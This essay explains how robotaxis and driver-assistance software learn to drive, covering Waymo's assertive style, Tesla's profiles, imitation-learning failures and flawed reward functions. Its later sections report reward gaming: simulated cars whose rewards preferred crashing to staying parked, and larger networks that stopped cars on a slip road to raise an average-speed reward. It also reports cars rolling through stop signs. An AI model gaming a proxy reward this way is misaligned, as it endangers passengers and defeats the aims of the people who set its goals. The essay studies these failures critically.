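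### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

A robotaxi company makes this choice for all its passengers at once. Waymo has moved towards bolder driving over several years. In a post about San Francisco, Waymo (2022) rejected fixed rules such as always staying 40 cm away from other objects, because a car in a dense city sometimes has to squeeze between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car. It also said that software it introduced the year before made its cars drive more confidently.

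By mid-2025 pedestrians could see the change. SFist (2025), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, described Waymos that started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Many human drivers do this, although it can break the law. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that its engineers had been testing more assertive behaviour. He argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they behave as people expect other drivers to.

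Chris Ludwick, another product director, gave a second reason in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). The article reports that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. Ludwick said the change was necessary for expanding the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck on a road with a double yellow line, where the law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. A human would go round the truck, and Waymos now do so too.

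Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after she once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds them at least as good as Uber drivers, though from the back seat she sometimes thinks that a gap was "really close".

People outside the cars were less pleased. While Marc Schreiber was using a crosswalk, a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Sophia Yen followed two Waymos that zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anybody change lanes. In San Bruno, police stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Bindley also discussed four-way stops in an NPR interview, which the Kentucky station WUKY carries as *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*. Waymos used to give way every time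 they arrived together with a human driver, but now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to go.

One weakness in Margines's argument about predictability is that Schreiber had learned to expect a very polite car, so the new behaviour was less predictable to him, however human it was. Pedestrians may adjust in time, but a company can change its cars' driving style overnight with a software update, and nobody tells pedestrians.

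It isn't clear how many of these manoeuvres Waymo intended. The company openly defends going round a stopped truck as a trade-off. The U-turn looks more like an error, and the remote operator who spoke to the police apologized and promised to look into it. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents, and Waymo denies that it tells its cars to break rules. The company has not disclosed whether the bolder behaviour was programmed by hand or learned.

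Despite the complaints about its cars, Waymo (2026) reported that, up to the end of March 2026, they had 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, and 84 per cent fewer involving cyclists, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. These totals combine the years before and after the cars began driving more assertively, so they can't show whether the change made the cars safer, as the company believes, or reduced their advantage over human drivers. They also exclude near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

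Cars with a more assertive driving policy can still hesitate in unfamiliar situations. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described Waymos that freeze or overreact to minor obstacles and cause traffic jams.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla lets the person in the driver's seat choose a driving style. Version 10.3 of its software, released in 2021, introduced profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. The Average and Assertive profiles allowed the car to roll through a stop sign illegally, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*. The feature let cars pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when the software detected nobody nearby. Early in 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla had made the trade-off clear by building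 the rolling stop into a profile that owners could select. Plenty of drivers would have made the same choice, but rolling stops were illegal even with the owner's consent.

Tesla owners could once set how far above the speed limit the car should drive. Tesla removed that setting in version 14, released in October 2025, and replaced it with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The profile also controls how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry. An owner who wants to keep up with fast traffic therefore has to accept more lane changes.

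Owners who wanted to go faster and owners who wanted to go slower both lost the ability to set the car's maximum speed. A writer for Electrek (2026) didn't mind speeding when the traffic around him did, but wanted to choose how far over the limit to go. Another owner complained to NHTSA in October 2025 that the Standard profile often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively, and that there was no longer a way to cap its speed. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, from Larry's World, reported a test in which only the Sloth profile kept to the limit and Standard exceeded it by enough to earn a ticket. To set an exact speed, the driver had to turn the software off.

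In August 2026 Tesla's Elluswamy confirmed that the setting would not return, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Confirms It Won't Restore FSD's Custom Max Speed Feature* (2026). Drivers can still brake at any moment, but the decision leaves them legally responsible for a speed that the software picks. When NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max, the agency stressed that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, in a statement quoted by Teslarati.

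### What a rider can do during a trip

People generally want in-car software to ask before it acts. For *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people, most of them in Germany, rated how independently an in-car assistant should carry out various tasks. Most averages fell between level 1 and level 2, where the assistant makes suggestions or needs approval. Choosing a parking space averaged 1.71 and starting to drive 1.07, while giving a weather update averaged 2.77. By that standard, Merritt's Tesla should have suggested the parking space and waited for his approval.

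Passengers in driverless taxis have more control over the cabin than over the driving. Deng and He's interviewees enjoyed choosing the music, setting the temperature and opening the windows without asking a driver. Several felt freer than in an ordinary taxi, although they had less influence over the driving. They could not pick a route or a driving mode, or stop mid-trip to buy a bottle of water, which a human driver would usually allow.

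Besides using the pull-over button and the support line, a Waymo passenger can enter a new destination in the app. The button and a new destination change where the car is going, but the software still controls every manoeuvre. They are more useful to a passenger who has changed plans than to one whose car is driving badly towards the right place.

In December 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to Phoenix airport when his Waymo began circling a car park in Scottsdale. He posted a video of the ride, which Fortune (2025) and many other outlets covered in January. The car circled about eight times, according to *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. Johns told the support agent that he had his seat belt on and couldn't get out, and asked whether somebody had hacked the car. The agent told him to open the "My Trips" page of the app, according to Autobody News' *Waymo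 Robotaxi Glitch Drives Passenger in Dizzying Loop*.

Accounts differ on how the circling ended. Autobody News wrote that Waymo's team "remotely regained control" of the car, which suggests that somebody drove it from a distance. In Ars Technica's *“I’m getting dizzy”*, Waymo said only that the agent "did help initiate maneuvers" that resolved the problem. The company put the delay at about five minutes, and Johns caught his flight. He wasn't sure whether he had been talking to a person. Waymo replied that all its support staff are human, but Johns had still not been told why the car had circled when the Ars Technica article was published.

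Waymo's remote staff can answer a question from the car, as one did about the Austin school bus, or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car's software still steers and brakes. This avoids the serious danger that a person driving over a mobile connection might see the road late or lose the picture altogether. But the staff may be unable to help when the software can't carry out a sensible suggestion.

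Daily Dot described such a case at a US Postal Service site. A Waymo carrying a passenger named Chen reached a locked gate and looped around the lot five times, while a supervisor warned that mail trucks were about to arrive. Remote staff could not get the car to leave the way it had come in, so Waymo had to send someone to unlock it and drive it out.

The Autopian defends remote help, arguing that a car that can't interpret a situation should be able to get help from someone who understands how the world works. That is a good reason to have remote staff, but they don't give the passenger much say. Johns could see at once that the car was going in circles, but he still had to persuade an agent, who then had to get the software to do something else.

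### When a car should obey

A stop button that worked immediately would have ended Johns's ride on the first lap. An abrupt stop carries little risk in a car park, but on a freeway it could leave the passenger in a stationary car with lorries approaching from behind. Hard braking can also hurt people, and it has injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis, according to *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026).

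Following a rider's instructions exactly can be dangerous at low speed too. One of Deng and He's interviewees had chosen a drop-off point in an app that promised the car could stop anywhere. The car stopped there, in the second lane from the kerb, with traffic queueing behind it and guardrails for 200 metres in both directions. He had to walk along the road with cars passing beside him. The app had not shown him the guardrails, and he had no way to ask the car to go a little further. A human driver would have ignored the instruction and found somewhere better.

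Passengers sometimes have information that the software lacks. At least two Waymos drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco on the Fourth of July 2026, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of them, said the car smelled as if it was on fire before it stalled at the next intersection. Cameras and lidar can't detect smells. People trapped in a car under attack have an equally good reason to want it to move, and may recognize the threat well before the software detects it.

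A passenger may also want something the car should refuse. Somebody who is late for a flight might ask it to speed past a school, though the children would bear most of the risk. A reasonable policy would make the car's response depend on who bears the risk. If a passenger asks for a larger gap or a lower speed, the car can usually comply at once. If a passenger asks it to go faster or push through a crowd, it should first check the danger to everyone else. The preference studies suggest that this policy would frustrate fewer people than one might expect, since most passengers want a more cautious car anyway. But driving slowly can also be dangerous, as when a car crawls along a fast road because its passenger is nervous.

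Sometimes a person outside the car should overrule both the passenger and the software. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person was directing traffic. One Waymo had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Earlier that month, California had banned the company's cars from freeways, and Waymo had then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

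Waymo's pull-over control lets the passenger end the trip, but the software chooses where to stop. This works well when the passenger has changed plans, but it is much less reliable when the software has misjudged the situation, because the same software must then choose the stopping place. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was trying to pull over. In Slade's ride through the construction zone, the same system that had just driven through the cones would have had to find a safe place to stop.

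## How copying human drivers goes wrong

Driving software may misjudge a situation because of how it learned to drive. According to *CRAFT* (2026), end-to-end driving policies are still trained largely by imitation. The simplest kind of imitation, behaviour cloning, trains a network to repeat what a human driver did in each recorded situation.

In the earlier steering example, the penalty was the squared error. Rahmani and colleagues note that networks which choose from a list of actions usually have a different penalty. It amounts to adjusting the network's numbers θ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible:

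$$\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the human waited behind the delivery van. If the network gave waiting a probability of 0.6, this example adds about −0.5 to the sum, but if it gave waiting 0.01, the example adds about −4.6. Training therefore corrects the network most strongly where it gave the human's action a very low probability.

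Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* to train networks on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. A network takes in five seconds of traffic and predicts the next eleven, picking each small movement from a fixed list much as a language model picks the next word. During training it always continues from what the human actually did, but on the road it has to continue from its own last move.

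### Small errors that carry the car off course

Suppose a policy steers slightly too far left in a bend. A second later the car is 20 cm closer to the centre line than the recorded drivers were. The view from there differs a little from those in the recordings, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car drifts further. Good drivers rarely wander, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The developers of ALVINN, a network that steered a van in the late 1980s, already knew about this problem.

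Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much such compounding errors can cost. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step as long as the car stays in situations like the recorded ones. Count one point for every wrong step. If no mistake affected what came after it, the expected total would be ε*T*. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T* points, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected total is at most:

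$$\varepsilon T+\varepsilon (T-1)+\dots+\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell's theorem, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) restates it, limits the expected number of mistakes to ε*T*², where *T* is the number of decisions in a drive and ε is the average chance of a mistake per decision in situations the human drivers encountered. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the car makes ten decisions a second. Over ten seconds, the car would make an average of 0.1 mistakes if none led to others, but the theorem allows up to 10. Over 100 seconds, it allows every decision to be wrong.

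That is a worst case, and a car that can recover from a mistake does much better. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved that the total error need only grow in proportion to *T* if training maximizes the probability of the expert's actions, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert exactly. But in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances to the system die out on their own.

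Much of the difference depends on whether the network can match the expert exactly. It can if the actions come from a short list, but a steering angle can always be off by a hundredth of a degree. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that picking movements from a list reduces compounding errors in their model for a similar reason. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time also helps, as does having demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations.

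Engineers have long tried to add the missing situations to the data. NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early network that turned camera images into steering, was also trained on artificially shifted and rotated views, according to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026). In DAgger, the driving policy drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the policy trains on those answers before driving again. People can't label enough situations for this to scale well, as *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out, so recent versions use a program as the expert.

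This is closed-loop training, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) compares it with more copying of human drivers. The paper uses AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres from the human driver's path. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets.

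Additional behaviour cloning brought the planned paths of one model, LTFv6, much closer to the human ones, reducing the average gap over three seconds from 4.34 metres to 0.60. But its driving score fell from 26.5 to 12.8 per cent. The team then let the model drive and had a teacher correct it with the actions the teacher would take in each situation the model reached. The teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning and had access to the exact position of everything in the scene. This raised the score to 41.8 per cent, although the planned paths were less like the human ones than after the extra cloning.

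Copying did help a second model, VaVAM. Its score rose from 3.9 to 25.2 per cent, probably in part because the model adapted to the simulator's images. Closed-loop training raised the score to 37.1 per cent.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system already used on roads. The shipped model scored zero in 247 of 433 simulated scenes. Training on human recordings and adding route inputs reduced that to 91, and closed-loop training reduced it further to about 35. The first drop partly reflects the route inputs, because the shipped model can't turn at intersections. In the closed-loop stage, a program generated steering corrections that brought the car back to roughly where the human had driven, but no corrections that slowed the car. Steering failures fell from 56 scenes to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15.

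All these results come from simulations in which the other cars mostly replay recordings and don't react, so a policy that learns to get back into its lane doesn't learn how a real driver in the next lane will respond.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A network can also connect an action with the wrong cue, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the braking always occur together, so the network can predict braking from the light alone. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian as its cue for braking.

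More information can make a car drive worse. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

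*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar shortcut in a simulated town. At ten examples a second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 examples of staying still and only one of setting off. The network learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car it drives may never move after the light changes. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem, and it became more common as they added training data.

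Both groups tested remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then compared different sets, either by letting the network act or by asking an expert, and kept the one that worked best. They tested this on simple control tasks and video games. Codevilla and colleagues made their network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as a second task, so that it would depend less on the speedometer reading. More drives succeeded, but some cars still got stuck.

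These experiments are old and used small networks, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard of imitation learning. Each form has needed either its own fix or expensive corrections from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. More data may not help. In one case the paper analyses, the network could reproduce part of its target perfectly by copying one of its inputs, so the shortcut was the exact solution to the training problem.

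Gao and colleagues saw behaviour that may be related to the inertia problem in a more recent model, the one shipped with openpilot. In closed-loop tests, the model's planned speed gradually fell towards zero, and in another simulator the car often stalled before reaching its goal. They did not establish whether the model had learned the same shortcut.

Removing the misleading input can cause other problems. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's current speed, so it can't learn that a stopped car stays stopped. But Da Col and colleagues found that at highway speed it planned paths suited to a much slower car. The controller, the software that turns the plan into steering and braking, couldn't brake hard enough to follow those paths and swerved instead. A passenger would have felt the car swerve on an open road for no visible reason.

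### Human rule-breaking in the data

Human drivers speed, roll through stop signs and cut corners, and behaviour cloning treats all of it as correct. How much of it the car copies depends on how the policy is trained and how it chooses actions. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers stop fully at a quiet stop sign and 30 roll across at 10 km/h. A policy that reproduces the recorded probabilities will roll across about 30 per cent of the time. One that always takes the most probable action will stop every time. A policy that outputs a single speed and trains on squared error will always cross at the average speed, 3 km/h, which breaks the law even though most of the drivers obeyed it.

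The simplest remedy is to copy better drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues used only the driving of Waymo's safety drivers, as a measure of quality. Instead of human drivers, Codevilla and colleagues recorded a program that always obeyed the rules. Software can also check the policy's plans before the car carries them out, as Waymo's validation layer does.

Strict rules can also make a car drive worse. Gao and colleagues' teaching program kept the car where the human had driven within the lane, and the human occasionally crossed a lane line. They chose not to penalize every crossing because that would have made the policy too rigid. A driver who crosses the line to give a cyclist more room is driving well, and a policy that never crosses it might stay stuck behind a delivery van. Training data don't have labels that distinguish this driver from one who drifted across while looking at a phone.

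Closed-loop training doesn't necessarily remove copied violations, because the tests may not measure them. AlpaSim's scoring doesn't include traffic lights, so running a red light doesn't lower a car's score unless the car also hits something or leaves its route. In Waymo's study, a simulated drive counted as a failure if the policy made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a policy could fail for keeping to the speed limit where the human was speeding.

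It is unclear how often self-driving cars on the road commit violations they learned from human drivers. In the incidents described earlier, neither Waymo nor Tesla attributed a violation to the drivers in its training data.

### Scenes with few examples

Most driving is uneventful, and behaviour cloning minimizes the average error across training examples. If a kind of scene makes up one in a million examples, a network can get it completely wrong with almost no effect on that average. Waymo's data set yields 541 million examples, so it would contain about 541 of that scene. But Waymo takes about nine overlapping examples from every half-minute of driving, so those 541 could come from only about 60 separate recordings.

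VaVAM swerved partly because fast scenes were rare in the two data sets used to train it to plan paths. Fewer than 1 per cent of their scenes involved speeds above 50 km/h, compared with 22 per cent in the test. Da Col and colleagues found that a limit on combined braking and sideways acceleration prevented the aggressive swerves and raised the closed-loop-trained model's score from 37.1 to 50.6 per cent. The limit kept the controller from turning a bad plan into a dangerous manoeuvre, but the network learned nothing about highways from it.

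More training data does not always improve a car that learns by copying human drivers. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and got most of their best results with 10. Their cars also reacted better to the vehicle models and colours that were most common in the data. All 100 hours came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours mostly repeated situations already in the smaller sets.

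Waymo's data were far more varied, with construction zones, emergency vehicles and freeways as well as dense city streets. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes and found that prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power to train larger networks on more examples. Failures in closed-loop simulation also fell, which is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. LTFv6 drove worse after extra cloning, but that cloning adjusted a finished model using 1,669 clips of 20 seconds, or about nine hours of driving, whereas Waymo trained its networks from scratch on a huge data set.

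The improvement may have a limit. Waymo's results fitted this curve better than one without the constant at the end:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

*L* is the prediction error and *C* is the computing power used for training. Since *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as *C* grows, and the error approaches *L*∞. Some error is inevitable because two people in the same situation may drive differently. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether *L*∞ reflected this unavoidable error or something they could fix, such as too little data or too much overlap between examples. They also found that the best driving network for a given amount of computing was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They tentatively suggest that this is because driving networks need more data to learn the less common kinds of driving.

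A newer remedy is a model that reasons in words before it acts, so that it can apply general knowledge to unfamiliar scenes. NVIDIA describes one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company started with a model already trained on images and text, then trained it on driving clips with written explanations that tie each decision to something visible in the scene. The explanations may mention only what the car could have seen when the decision was made, because those in earlier data sets sometimes relied on later events.

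On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that output only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. Many failures remain, however, and the model's written reasons may not match what the car does.

In 2026 Da Col and colleagues tested a later model in the series, Alpamayo 1.5, which scored 55.2 per cent, well above their own two models. That doesn't show that reasoning caused the higher score, since Alpamayo is many times larger and was trained on much more data. Another large model, Qwen-Drive 1.0, scored only 25.4 per cent. Both large models took about a second to produce each plan, which Da Col and colleagues consider too slow for real driving. NVIDIA reported a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in its own road tests.

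### Why fixing one behaviour is difficult

A learned policy uses the same millions of numbers to produce all its behaviour, so it has no separate line of code for stop signs or roadworks that an engineer could correct. To fix one manoeuvre, engineers usually add examples of the right behaviour and train again, which changes numbers that other manoeuvres also depend on.

Retraining without new examples can change how a car drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on the same data and varied only the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of the examples. One version often ran into other vehicles, while another crashed less but kept stopping when there was no threat, and ran out of time. Across 12 training runs, success rates in dense traffic varied by up to 42 per cent. Starting from a network that had already learned to recognize images reduced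 this only to 38 per cent. Engineers who add examples, retrain once and see a fault disappear therefore can't be sure that the new examples fixed it.

A fix can also miss variants of the fault. Examples of a school bus seen from behind may do little for a bus that is half hidden by a lorry, and the dependence on vehicle colour in Codevilla and colleagues' tests shows how narrow a learned reaction can be. Closed-loop training in *Lao Siji* greatly improved turns, but left turns were still the model's weakest kind of scene, and drives with crossing traffic showed no clear improvement. (Waymo's school-bus fix, after which incidents continued, may not be an example, because the company hasn't said whether the software it changed was learned.)

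*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each correction to a driving policy can expose new mistakes, because the policy then drives differently and gets into different situations. Later training can also erase earlier corrections. Nor does a crash show which decision caused it. The car may have chosen the wrong lane several seconds earlier, when everything still looked fine.

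Their method looks for moments before a failure when a better path was still available, and trains the policy to choose that path. It mixes new corrections with old ones so that the policy doesn't forget the old ones. After a few rounds, a planner with moderate results became one of the best on a standard set of simulated tests. So repeated repair can work, at least in simulation and when the old corrections stay in the training data.

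Because the shipped model tended to slow to a stop, Gao and colleagues added rules that kept its speed up. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which they knew the human driver's timing, their car was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They think the speed rules may have contributed, but they did not test the car without them.

Side effects like this are easy to miss. In *Lao Siji*'s 433-scene test, Gao and colleagues treated a change in the average score as real only if it exceeded 0.020, even with three training runs. A new version could fail completely in eight scenes that the old one had handled perfectly, and the drop in the average would still look like noise. A fault that appears once in 10,000 drives would probably not show up in the test.

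Engineers can add hand-written rules around the network, and adjust them, without retraining it. Gao and colleagues limited the car's speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When they removed that limit, the number of scenes with at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76. But the rule covers only the vehicle ahead, and the car still hit crossing and oncoming traffic in left turns.

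## How a flawed reward teaches unwanted manoeuvres

A policy trained purely by reinforcement learning has no recordings of human drivers to copy, so it can't pick up their bad habits. But engineers have to write a reward function that covers everything they care about in a drive. If they forget something or give it too little weight, training won't teach the policy to protect it.

### Turning a drive into one number

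Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms that researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most designs add the terms together, and some multiply each by a weight first:

$$r_t=w_{s}\,r_{\text{safety}}+w_{p}\,r_{\text{progress}}+w_{c}\,r_{\text{comfort}}+w_{r}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

Here *t* is a time step, often a tenth of a second. The return, *G*, is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip, and training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

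Suppose the formula gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 5 for crossing the centre line and 1,000 for a collision. The car is behind the stopped delivery van, with 100 metres of street beyond it, and the van will not move before the simulated trip ends. Waiting earns nothing. Pulling out earns 100 points for progress, loses 5 for crossing the line, and loses an average of 10 more from the 1 per cent risk of a collision. Pulling out therefore scores 85 points on average, although few passengers would accept a 1 per cent risk of a crash to get past a van.

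This formula also leaves out the distance between the car and the cyclist. A pass at 30 cm scores as well as one at 1.5 metres, provided they don't touch. A tighter pass is a little quicker, so the car covers more ground before the trip ends and gets a higher return. Over many attempts, the gap shrinks until the risk of contact outweighs the time saved. The same can happen to anything else the formula leaves out, if sacrificing it gains more of something the formula rewards.

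Reward functions often leave out comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose functions have no comfort term. Safety terms can also be crude. If every collision carries the same penalty, a scrape in a car park counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative makes the penalty proportional to *v*² + 0.5, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash at 15 m/s is penalized nearly nine times as heavily as one at 5 m/s. Other designs also penalize near misses, using the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

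### Rewards that preferred a crash to staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the other settings that define the task, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

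The simplest test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Any sensible person would prefer the parked car. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward function gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car could earn back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earned about 501 points and staying parked earned none. Another reward function, from 2020, deducted points whenever the car was slower than its desired speed. A car that crashed halfway scored 175, while one that stayed parked until time ran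 out scored about −3,711.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and trip lengths, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, so judging it by road standards is unfair.

When a reward function deducts points for waiting, a car can also score better by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it. A reward function from 2019 deducted 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. If something blocked the road and the car could not get round it, waiting ten seconds lost as many points as ramming it. Ramming it also ended the simulated trip, so the car stopped losing points.

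### How many kilometres per crash a reward tolerates

A reward function can rank parking above crashing and still accept far too many crashes. To measure its tolerance, Knox and colleagues consider a gamble. If the car sets off, it arrives safely with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when both have the same expected return:

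$$G(\text{idle})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Moving the terms with *p* to one side and those with 1 − *p* to the other gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G(\text{idle})-G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success})-G(\text{idle})}$$

Each successful trip covers the full distance and each crash happens after half of it, so the distance driven per crash is:

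$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times \text{trip length in km}$$

Suppose a 10 km trip has a return of 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing halfway. Driving breaks even with staying parked at 10/100, or 0.1, successful trips per crash. Adding the half trip driven before the crash gives 0.6 trips, or 6 km, per crash. A car that crashed every 7 km would therefore have a higher average return than one that stayed parked.

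Human drivers in the United States travel about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, according to official statistics cited in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). To match that rate, the car in the example would have to complete about 80,000 successful trips per crash, so a reward that required this would have to give the crashing trip a return of about −8 million. The paper also quotes a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for more difficult driving, such as in San Francisco, which would still require a return of about −248,000.

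The two reward functions that passed the parking test allowed a crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37 to account for the added risk from drinking. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, but only a very large error could close a gap of that size.

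#### The objection that the car won't move

A heavy penalty can teach a policy to stay still. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that in their simulator, the policy at first acts almost at random, so it hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal. Training therefore associates accelerating with penalties and makes it less likely, and the car learns to avoid the edge by not moving. With a penalty of millions, a policy might never discover that it can reach its goal safely.

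Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. Engineers could instead start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The right penalty early in training depends on how badly the policy drives, even though the harm done by a crash doesn't. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest making the policy explore enough early in training to reach its goal, or ending the trip at a collision without deducting anything, so that the car loses only the reward it could still have earned.

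A car trained with a tolerant reward function doesn't necessarily crash as often as the function allows. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their policy 1 point for reaching a goal and deducted 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. By Knox and colleagues' formula, that tolerates a crash every 1.25 trips. In tests, only about 0.4 per cent of the simulated cars collided on trips of up to nine seconds, which is still a crash roughly every half hour of driving. In most scenes the car can avoid a collision without losing much time, so a small penalty is enough. The size of the penalty matters more when safety and progress conflict. Collisions were more common when a car had a distant goal and little time, because it tried to squeeze past others.

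### Loopholes that simulated cars have found

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic reward loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that researchers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and tried again.

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe this process for a simulated motorway in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A large reward for speed made the car accelerate constantly and soon crash. When they reduced this reward, the car learned to change lanes to avoid collisions, but then kept switching between empty lanes. They stopped this by adding a reward for staying in the right-hand lane. Knox and colleagues warn that such fixes may work only in the conditions in which the designers observed the car.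 For instance, a reward for keeping right could discourage a car from moving left to give a broken-down vehicle more room.

This bonus is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to the result the designers want, instead of rewarding the result itself. At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. In the racing game, one of the reward functions rewarded the car for staying near the middle of the track, so the car didn't learn the faster line through bends.

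#### Cars that refuse to merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, self-driving cars on a slip road had to join a busy motorway. The real aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars, which usually goes with shorter journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the self-driving cars on the slip road, leaving their passengers stuck there.

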